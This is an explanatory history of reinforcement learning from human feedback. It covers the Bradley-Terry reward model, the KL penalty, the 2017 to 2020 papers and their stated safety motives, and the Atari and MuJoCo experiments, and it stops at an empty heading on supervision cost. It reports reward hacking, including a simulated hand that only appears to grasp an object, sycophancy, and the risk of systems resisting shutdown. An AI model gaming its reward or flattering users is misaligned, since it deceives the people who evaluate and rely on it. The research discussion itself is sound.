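# Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences, from Safety Research to ChatGPT

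## How a model is trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial intelligence system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare two or more things the system has done, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the best. Engineers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any piece of behaviour to predict how people would rank it. They then adjust the original system until its behaviour scores highly. Researchers at two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the method to deep neural networks in 2017, calling it reinforcement learning from human preferences and testing it on video games and simulated robots. By 2022 OpenAI was using it on its commercial language models, and in November of that year it released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained this way.

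"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presented the method as progress on a safety problem, which is that a machine may pursue the goal its designers wrote down and still not do what they wanted. Researchers call the effort to make a system do what people intend "alignment". Some use the word to mean that a system should do what today's user asks, while others mean that much more capable future systems should remain safe. A method that serves the first aim also tends to make a better product, so a company's use of it is little evidence of the company's motives.

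It is also debatable how much of ChatGPT's success the method explains. Lambert (2026) called it "the technique that enabled the massive success" of ChatGPT's release in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also recalled that many companies doubted after the release whether they needed the method, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. Instruction tuning is further training on example answers, without human comparisons.

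### Why some rewards are hard to write

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A policy is the rule or network that chooses actions in some setting. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat whose reward is +1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random. After many episodes it switches the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one. This task is easy to specify because its reward fits in one line, and a video game that keeps a score is just as easy.

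Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a reward for tidying a table would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and that nobody knows quite which function. A designer might reward the robot when its camera detects fewer objects on the table. The policy with the highest score might then push the plates onto the floor or turn the camera to the wall. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the reward without doing what people wanted.

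A good summary of an article is no easier to define. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Replacing "denied" with "confirmed" lowers a summary's score only slightly but reverses its meaning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they applied the method to language because a programmed reward is a poor proxy for the real goal in tasks like this.

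An alternative is for a person to demonstrate the task. The system then either copies the behaviour or infers a reward function that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). But this requires someone who can perform the task. Few people can steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, but people can usually tell whether it is moving well. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted a method for goals that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. They also wanted it to work with non-experts, scale to large problems, and require little human time.

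People don't have time to score everything the policy does, because deep reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they judge a small sample, and the reward model extrapolates from their judgments to score the rest.

### The training loop

Training starts with collecting comparisons. In the 2017 system, software showed a labeler pairs of one- or two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. Labelers are people paid to compare outputs or, in later work, to write example answers. The labeler picked the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or marked them as impossible to compare, in which case the software left the pair out. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores out of ten because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and because they were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Ziegler and colleagues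 found something similar with text, where people asked for absolute scores could not make fine distinctions consistently.

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward that the model predicts over clip A, and r(B) for the total over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

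P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Dividing through by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so only the gap between the two rewards matters, and adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Chess ratings work in the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose A 73% of the time.

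Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the recorded choices. For each comparison the training software computes a cross-entropy loss, a penalty for having given low probability to what the labeler actually chose:

loss = −( μ(A) × log P(A over B) + μ(B) × log P(B over A) )

Here log is the natural logarithm, and μ records the labeler's judgment. If the labeler chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler chose A and 1.31 when the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons.

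People also make mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. The 73% then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%, however large the gap. The adjustment matters most when a labeler slips. Suppose the model puts A ahead of B by 10 and a tired labeler clicks on B. That click adds about 10 to the training loss without the adjustment and about 3 with it, so a few careless answers distort the reward model much less.

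Ordinary reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy, with the reward model's output in place of a hand-written reward. Any suitable algorithm will do in principle, but the reward keeps changing as new judgments arrive, so Christiano and colleagues favored policy gradient methods, which cope well with such changes. The formula does not fix the zero point of the rewards, so they also rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

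The last step in the loop is to collect new comparisons from the labelers. As the policy changes, it produces behaviour unlike anything people have judged, and the reward model's scores for that behaviour are unreliable. Because the policy is trained to score well, it will learn behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. New comparisons of the policy's current behaviour correct these errors. Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In their system, labelers compared clips, the reward model trained on their judgments, and the policy trained on the updated rewards, all at the same time.

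They also tried to use the labelers' time well by training several reward models on different samples of the data and asking labelers to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They described this rule as crude, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

### The version for language models

Unlike a game player, a language model starts this process already trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues a document, whereas a chatbot would answer a question. Lambert wrote that a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" In another of Lambert's examples, the prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly supplies George W. Bush but continues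 with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights, while Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences.

The contrast is striking, but it does not isolate the effect of human comparisons, because Tülu 3 had been through several kinds of further training. One was supervised fine-tuning, a more general name for instruction tuning. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and continue training the model on them to predict the next piece of text, usually counting only the answer towards the loss. This alone teaches a model to reply in a question-and-answer format. Lambert credited RLHF, which comes afterwards, with the warmth, style and reliability of the replies. If that division is right, much of the visible difference between a base model and a chatbot comes from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons.

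A supervised example trains the model to reproduce one answer piece by piece. A comparison covers whole answers and gives the reward model a negative example, the rejected answer, as well as the chosen one.

In the language version, the policy is the language model. It receives a prompt x, such as an article to summarize, and its entire answer y counts as a single action with a single reward. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four answers at a time, because a long prompt takes effort to read and they wanted more than one judgment from each reading. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to four answers. The predicted probability of choosing one answer is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability for the answer the labeler picked. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) The reward model also has to process language,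 so the team built it from the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number.

They then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used in its language work from 2019 to 2022. PPO restrains the size of each update. A second restraint concerns the total distance travelled, and Ziegler and colleagues put it into the reward:

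R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

R is the reward that the policy trains on, and r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The current policy gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and the starting model with probability ρ(y|x). The developers choose β, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. The log of the ratio π(y|x)/ρ(y|x), averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

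Suppose β = 0.1 and we are comparing two answers to one prompt. The reward model gives the first answer 2.0. Its log ratio is 5, which means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write it, so its total is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. The second answer gets 1.8 from the reward model and has a log ratio of 1 (the policy is about 2.7 times as likely to write it), so its total is 1.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. The second answer has the higher total despite its lower reward. If β is below 0.05, the first answer has the higher total. At β = 0.01, for example, the totals are 1.95 and 1.79.

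Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model can score meaningfully. In their experiments on writing style, labelers judged only the style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Choosing the penalty's weight, β, is a matter of judgment, and runs with the same β could drift by quite different amounts. In some experiments, the software therefore raised or lowered β by at most 2% at a time to hold the drift at a chosen level.

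The researchers could collect a single batch of comparisons of the starting model's answers, or keep collecting comparisons during training. In the continuing version, labelers also judged the policy's new answers, and the software retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. The single-batch version is much simpler to operate. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT used the order that became standard: supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning.

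The instructions given to labelers and the labelers' own habits determine what "better" means, since the formulas don't define it. AI companies mostly ask labelers to judge helpfulness, which is how well an answer serves the user's request, and harmlessness, which is the avoidance of harmful output. Labelers may also reward qualities that nobody asked them to reward. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and the policy will learn to agree. This failure is called sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

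### Learning from people's judgments before 2017

The idea of training on human judgments is older than its use in safety research. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch a program play Tetris and send it numerical rewards for its moves. The program built a model of the person's rewards and chose the move it predicted would get the highest reward. By its third game, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. Knox and Stone reported that it learned ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer, though this doesn't show which program would eventually play better. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) reported that people without technical training could teach programs in two domains without a coded reward function. They wanted systems such as self-driving cars to learn without a long run of serious mistakes.

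When people score a program's moves directly, their scores may depend on how well the program is already doing. A trainer may praise a beginner's move but give no praise when an expert makes the same one. TAMER treats feedback as a fixed property of the move, but the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes later work that treats it as relative to the program's current performance. Comparisons partly avoid this problem because a labeler sees two clips side by side and can judge each against the other.

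Rankings entered the field through robotics. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where the goal belongs to the swarm as a whole and nobody knows what reward to give each robot. An expert who can neither write the reward nor demonstrate the behaviour can still say which of two performances was better. In their procedure, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The robot then updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks the next policy to show, based on how much ranking it is likely to help. In two simulated tasks, a car that must climb out of a valley and a model of cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

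In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* had an expert compare two short runs from the same starting point, because short runs are easier to judge than whole solutions. The algorithm assumed that the expert had an ideal policy in mind and tried to infer it from the answers. The experiments covered four standard test problems and used an automated expert that already knew the target policy, so they show that the inference works when the answers fit its assumptions, but not how well it would work with real people.

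Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for judgments was close to Wilson's. They said their main addition was scale. Akrour and colleagues had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a reward that was a simple weighted sum of features. The 2017 team worked on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games that the policy sees as images, and used deep networks for both the policy and the reward. They also used short clips, which were quick to judge, and so collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work with less than ten times as much human labour.

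The claim of novelty is therefore a modest one, and it bears on the question of motive. The earlier authors had ordinary engineering reasons for learning from human judgments: costly trials, awkward robots, goals that resist a formula. Christiano and colleagues kept those reasons and added the worry about misaligned machines. The main works of the following years are these:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train game players and simulated robots on comparisons of short clips.
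- 2018: Ibarz and colleagues, also from OpenAI and DeepMind, add human demonstrations to the comparisons in Atari games.
- 2018: Leike and colleagues at DeepMind propose reward models as a research programme for alignment.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI apply comparisons to a language model, GPT-2, for writing style and summaries.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI use comparisons to train larger models to summarize.
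- Early 2022: Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI publish InstructGPT, a set of models that follow users' instructions.
- April 2022: Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, train an assistant for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and describes its training as InstructGPT's, with slight differences in data collection.

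## The goals stated in papers and announcements, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave five main reasons for training systems on human comparisons. First, people can recognize some goals that they cannot write down. Second, a system with a badly written goal may act against people's values. Third, human supervision cost too much to combine with deep reinforcement learning, so the researchers wanted to reduce the amount needed. Fourth, reinforcement learning had little use outside games and simulations because reward functions were seldom available elsewhere. Fifth, the researchers wanted a component for later schemes in which AI systems would help people judge other AI systems. Most of the papers and announcements combine several of these reasons, so calling the method purely a safety proposal is too simple.

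### The problem as stated in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out the problem that later papers cited. Their subject was accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, later co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers on human comparisons.

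Amodei and colleagues use a robot that cleans an office as their running example. If the designer rewards it only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. In another case, the designer can tell success from failure but can't check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and put lost phones aside. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would catch its mistakes, but nobody can ask them about every object. Amodei and colleagues called this second problem scalable oversight.

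Learning from comparisons needs neither a written objective nor constant checking, so it addresses cases where either is impractical. However, a system that learns from a limited sample of judgments may still extrapolate from them badly, a danger that Amodei and colleagues had described.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) deliberately used ordinary examples. Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent machines, but the paper argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the work, called it essential to ground such concerns in real machine learning research. Amodei et al. also expected that progress on these problems would lead to more useful AI systems. Christiano and Amodei had already chosen to discuss safety in practical engineering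 terms, so practical language in their later papers is only weak evidence that they were not thinking about safety.

### Goals that people can recognize but not write down

Christiano and colleagues began their 2017 paper by noting that reinforcement learning's recent successes had come in domains with a well-specified reward, but that many tasks have goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". Some version of this motivation appears in all the later work.

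OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the paper, gave the example of a simulated robot learning to do a backflip. The robot learned from under an hour of human feedback, and its backflip was more elegant than the one produced by a reward function the researchers had spent two hours writing. They thought that feedback could often let people specify a goal "more intuitively and quickly" than code. This argument from convenience would appeal to an engineer with no interest in safety.

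The fullest treatment came the next year in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a research programme at DeepMind on the premise that users often understand their own goals only implicitly. The programme assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The paper gives yes-or-no questions as an exception to the second assumption, because a bare "yes" is no easier to check than to produce, although an explanation is usually easier to check.

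If judging a task is easier than doing it, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues did not expect this from imitation, because a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. They concluded that imitation would probably not stay competitive in the longer term, though it might serve as a stepping stone. They made this argument about capability as part of a safety agenda.

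Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave more specific reasons why imitation falls short for text. Supervised fine-tuning treats both an invented fact and an unexpected synonym as departures from the example, though only the invented fact matters to a reader. It also trains the model to reproduce people's bad summaries along with their good ones.

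### Misalignment between values and objectives

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues gave the safety reason second. They first wrote that overcoming the need for a written reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". In the next paragraph they wrote that the difficulty of writing rewards lay behind recent concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". For those concerns they cited Amodei and colleagues, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's article "Should we fear supersmart robots?", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. They were therefore considering long-term risks as well as robots that perform tasks badly, though they never used the word "safety" in the body of the paper.

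The announcements gave the reasons for the work in a different order from the paper, starting with safety. OpenAI opened with "building safe AI systems" and warned that getting a complex goal slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind's post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), gave nearly the same warning and described a central question of technical safety research as how people can tell a system what they want and, importantly, what they do not want. OpenAI called its own post representative of its safety team's work and said the two organizations planned to continue collaborating on long-term safety.

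Leike and colleagues devoted their 2018 agenda to the "agent alignment problem", which they defined as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They hoped that a good enough reward model would solve many safety problems at once, such as systems resisting being switched off, causing irreversible side effects or cheating when unsupervised.

They gave a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. A history is the record of everything the system has observed and done. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as people want and avoids all these problems. A reward function can then give a reward every few steps if the history so far belongs to H, and none otherwise. If H is not empty, a policy that collects the most reward will keep its behaviour inside H. This proves that a suitable reward function exists but doesn't show how to find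 it. They acknowledged that the reward model might be unable to represent such a function, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback. They also thought that the system might exploit errors in the learned reward, which they called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They stressed that success was not guaranteed.

Two years later, Stiennon and colleagues used "misalignment" for a more everyday problem, the gap between imitating human-written text and producing a good summary. They first presented the work as a way to improve summaries, and later wrote that it was "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about AI systems that do not do what people want. They wrote that invented facts in summaries are easy to spot and do little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

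In a closing discussion of wider effects, they wrote that the work was "primarily motivated" by the benefits of aligning algorithms with the designer's preferences. They gave video recommendations that promote click-bait as a present problem and the safety of more capable systems as a future one. The two statements are compatible, because matching the designer's preferences covers both. But they do not make long-term safety the primary motive, and quoting only "primarily motivated" could easily suggest that they do.

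The documents also differ about whose wishes count. Leike and colleagues wanted the system to follow the user's intentions, while Stiennon and colleagues wrote of the designer's preferences. The 2018 agenda covers one system serving one user and leaves aside how to combine different people's preferences. A company that sells a chatbot has to address this, because its own wishes, its users' wishes and its labelers' judgments may all differ. OpenAI's researchers had already met part of this problem when they reported, in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement of the work by Ziegler and colleagues, that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own". Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked closely with their labelers to reduce the mismatch, but only for summaries, where they thought it fairly easy to decide what was good. They wrote that on subjects where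 people disagree, developers should involve the groups the technology affects.

### Affordable supervision

Christiano and colleagues presented a lower cost of human oversight as one of their main achievements, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. They estimated that one Atari run used about $25 of computing, and that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labor, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further.

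In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that a person had to review only about 0.1% of the system's behaviour, but that this could still mean thousands of pairs of clips, too many for real-world problems. They also argued for keeping people involved throughout training for safety, because a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour.

The 2018 agenda connects cost to safety more directly. Leike and colleagues wanted a method that was scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable method would keep working for systems that outperform people in many fields. With an economical method, training an aligned system would cost no more, and the system would perform no worse, than with other methods. This was meant to "defuse incentives for the creation of unaligned agents", since developers would be tempted to use something else if the safe method produced a worse or more expensive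 system. A pragmatic method would be good enough in practice without solving every safety problem.

Stiennon and colleagues listed the computing time and labor their method required as a limitation. Reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days), and labelers spent thousands of hours on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues defended the method by arguing that it would probably scale better than demonstrations to tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time.

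### Wider use, and whether anyone mentioned an assistant

Every paper on the method from these years includes an argument about usefulness. Christiano and colleagues ended theirs by calling the work a step towards practical applications in complex real-world tasks, and hoped that powerful systems would serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Leike and colleagues opened the 2018 agenda by saying that the lack of suitable reward functions was an obstacle to applying reinforcement learning to real problems. They thought reinforcement learning could in principle cover "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer".

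In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues explicitly separated the two kinds of reason, writing that human feedback on language mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they argued that training on examples alone cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues from its own output. They singled out dialogue because the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person taking part in it, and because a long conversation gives a model more chances to drift away from its training examples.

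None of these papers or the two 2017 announcements describes an assistant that a company planned to sell. The 2018 agenda by Leike and colleagues comes closest. It mentions ordering food and answering emails as simple tasks for machine learning, and software engineering and running a business as complex ones. It later uses a "personal assistant" as an example of danger, because there are emails such an assistant should never write. It also borrows the phrase "minimal viable product" from business to mean a method that achieves alignment well enough in practice.

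In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues listed dialogue among the tasks to which others could apply their method, along with translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music. They also recommended a thorough study of their models' possible harms before anyone deployed them in "user-facing applications", and warned that the same techniques could make models better at manipulating people or making them dependent. These remarks suggest that they expected such models to reach the public. The paper does not set out a product plan, but research papers rarely do, so this does not show that OpenAI had none.

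### A component for judging what people cannot judge

One reason had much less to do with any product of the time. People can compare two backflips or two summaries, but they cannot reliably judge a long piece of machine code or the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues proposed to deal with this by repeating the method, which they called recursive reward modeling. They described it as follows:

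1. Users train a first system, A₁, on their own judgments, as in ordinary reward modeling.
2. Users train a second system, A₂, on a harder task, with help from A₁ in evaluating the results.
3. A₂ then helps users evaluate a third system, and so on, so that system Aₖ₋₁ always helps to judge system Aₖ.

Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to give one judgment is slow. A helper could summarize the plot, check the grammar and report how the characters develop, and each of these jobs is easier than writing the book. Users can train the helper by ordinary reward modeling, then use its reports to help them judge the novels.

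The paper compared this with a result from the theory of computation. Some problems have solutions that may be very hard to find but are quick to check, such as a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Ordinary reward modeling resembles the statement ∃x φ(x), which means "there is an x for which φ holds". The system proposes a behaviour x, and φ is the user's check that x is good. With a helper, the statement becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is an x such that φ holds for every y". A₂ proposes x, A₁ replies with y, and the user judges them together. For example, x could be a research plan and y an objection, so a good plan is one that survives every objection. Each extra helper adds another layer and lets the user judge harder problems.

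The comparison depends on the user's final check being right, as it always is in a computation. But people make mistakes, and a system can learn to exploit them. OpenAI's 2017 announcement described a simulated robot that learned to put its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow from one system to the next. They also pointed out that if the helpers overlooked some aspect of the task, the new system might do anything in that respect.

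OpenAI worked on language partly to prepare for schemes of this sort. Ziegler and colleagues named recursive reward modeling and two related proposals, amplification and debate. In amplification, people and AI systems break a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers, and developers train the next system on the result. In debate, two systems argue over a question and a person decides which made the more true and useful statements. All three require people and machines to exchange complex ideas, so Ziegler and colleagues saw using human preferences in language as a step towards them. Stiennon and colleagues were "particularly interested" in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training systems to help evaluate it.

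This motive is the best evidence that the language papers had a long-term safety purpose. Better summaries were immediately useful, but a company whose models still invented facts when summarizing short posts had little use for an elaborate method of supervising systems that people cannot judge without help.

### The reasons side by side

The table gives the form in which each reason appears. A dash means that the authors did not offer it as a reason.

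| Document | Goals hard to write | Misalignment | Affordable supervision | Wider use | AI help with judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Side effects that nobody can list | Main subject, as accidents | Scalable oversight | More useful systems | — |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Opening reason | After usefulness | Feedback on under 1% of interactions | Greater impact for deep RL | — |
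| OpenAI, announcement, 2017 | Quicker than writing code | Opening reason | Further cuts planned | — | — |
| Leike and colleagues, announcement, 2017 | No goal specified in advance | Opening reason | About 0.1% of behaviour reviewed | Real-world problems | — |
| Leike and colleagues, agenda, 2018 | Users know goals only implicitly | Main subject | No extra cost or loss of performance | From emails to running a business | Recursive reward modeling |
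| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Programmed rewards are poor proxies | Safety side | — | Capability side, especially dialogue | Preparation for three schemes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Opening reason, as summary quality | Long-term concern, second | — | Any task where people can compare outputs | Systems that help people evaluate |

Misalignment appears as a reason in every document in the table, and wider use appears in all but one. AI help with judging changes the most, from absent in 2017 to present in every later document.

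### How far published reasons reveal motives

The dates are the strongest evidence of the original goals. Researchers at both laboratories gave safety as a reason for the work in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, so nobody invented that reason afterwards to make a product look responsible. Usefulness was also an early goal, since the first paragraph of the 2017 paper mentions it.

It is much harder to tell how much each reason mattered, because authors choose what to emphasize for their readers. Machine learning researchers tend to look for wide application and better results, which may explain why safety comes second in the 2017 paper. A company has reason to sound responsible in a public announcement, and OpenAI's also invited readers to apply to join its safety team. These pressures work in opposite directions, so the order of the reasons in any one document is a poor guide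 to their importance. The researchers also wrote only on behalf of themselves and their teams, and the executives who funded the work may have had other reasons that do not appear in research papers. Christiano described his aims again after ChatGPT's release, but by then he knew how the method had turned out.

The researchers' releases provide a partial check on their stated goals. Ziegler and colleagues released code and some of their human judgments, and Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. A company that expected the method to be its main commercial advantage would have had a reason to keep these private. But the releases are only modest evidence of the researchers' goals, because researchers also publish to build a reputation, and the code released in 2019 worked only with a small version of GPT-2.

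Commercial adoption does not establish motive either. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned training to match other methods on cost and performance so that developers would have no reason to avoid it. A company that adopted the method purely for profit would still have served that aim.

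## Experiments with game players and simulated robots

The 2017 experiments tested whether a policy could learn a task from comparisons alone. Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the policy during training and then used to measure its performance. Eight of these tasks involved simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and seven were Atari video games. This design made success measurable, but it tested the method on goals that somebody had already written down. The team also trained three behaviours with no written reward, and the evidence for those consists of videos.

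### Tasks with a hidden reward

Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm read one or two sentences about a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so each experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The basic instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen". Contractors who judged a game first had to play it for five minutes.

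The researchers compared these runs with two others. In one, a program replaced the labeler and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, a method called synthetic feedback. In the other, the policy trained directly on the true reward. The researchers also removed cues that could reveal the task. A robot's episode normally ends when the robot falls over, so the policy could have learned from the endings alone that falling was bad. They removed these endings and covered the score display in the games with a black patch.

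On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, except on a robot called Ant, where it did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told labelers to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The hand-written reward included a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

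The contractors' instructions were quite precise. For the Hopper robot, they were told to give first priority to moving right and to break ties by height, which is almost a reward function in words. The robot results therefore support the aim of letting non-experts teach a machine, but provide much less evidence about goals that nobody can spell out.

These results also rest on little data. Each human-feedback curve is a single run, which can show that the method works but not how often. The synthetic curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. For two of the eight robots, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the authors did the labeling for lack of time. Reinforcement learning varies a lot from run to run. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a side project to reproduce the system, in which settings that had worked on a very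 simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, turned out to succeed in only one run out of three.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policies did slightly better on the robot tasks than policies trained on the true reward. A peer reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper in 2017, called this "highly unexpected", because the comparisons were derived from the true reward and should have carried less information. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward might be better shaped, meaning that it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward and so guided the policy earlier. They also thought the scale of the rewards or a training setting might explain the difference. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

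On the Atari games, policies trained with synthetic feedback matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong and caught up slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. They never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout, though they improved a good deal. Human feedback, at 5,500 comparisons a game, usually did about as well as the same amount of synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and often performed like synthetic feedback with 40% fewer labels. The researchers suspected that human feedback did worse because of labeling errors, disagreements between contractors, and uneven working hours, which concentrated the labels in a few parts of the game.

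Qbert was the clearest failure. The policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. This is harsher than the results in the paper, where policies trained on synthetic feedback scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

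In Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars, training on human feedback beat the baseline algorithm, which was trained on the game's own score. A policy that explores at random seldom overtakes anyone, so the baseline learned very little. Human labelers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy learned from that. Its performance was comparable to what DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, achieves with the ordinary score, so the human guidance was useful, but the baseline was also weak.

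### Behaviours with no written reward

The three new behaviours were closer to what the method was designed for. Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the policy learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this.

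The researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviours themselves, so the results do not show that non-experts can teach new skills. They also did not measure the results, because they had no written reward to measure them against. Rahtz later reproduced the Enduro behaviour with human comparisons, in a version of the game with a time limit that kept the weather from changing. But a few hundred comparisons covered nearly every position the car could take on the track, so Rahtz could not tell how much the reward model had generalized and how much it had memorized examples.

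Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to write a reward by hand for behaviours such as the backflip, but OpenAI published one for the backflip alongside its announcement. The formula multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that rises with its height, its backward speed and the work done by its joints. Because the formula worked, the example shows only that comparisons were more convenient, not that the goal was impossible to write.

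### What the supervision cost

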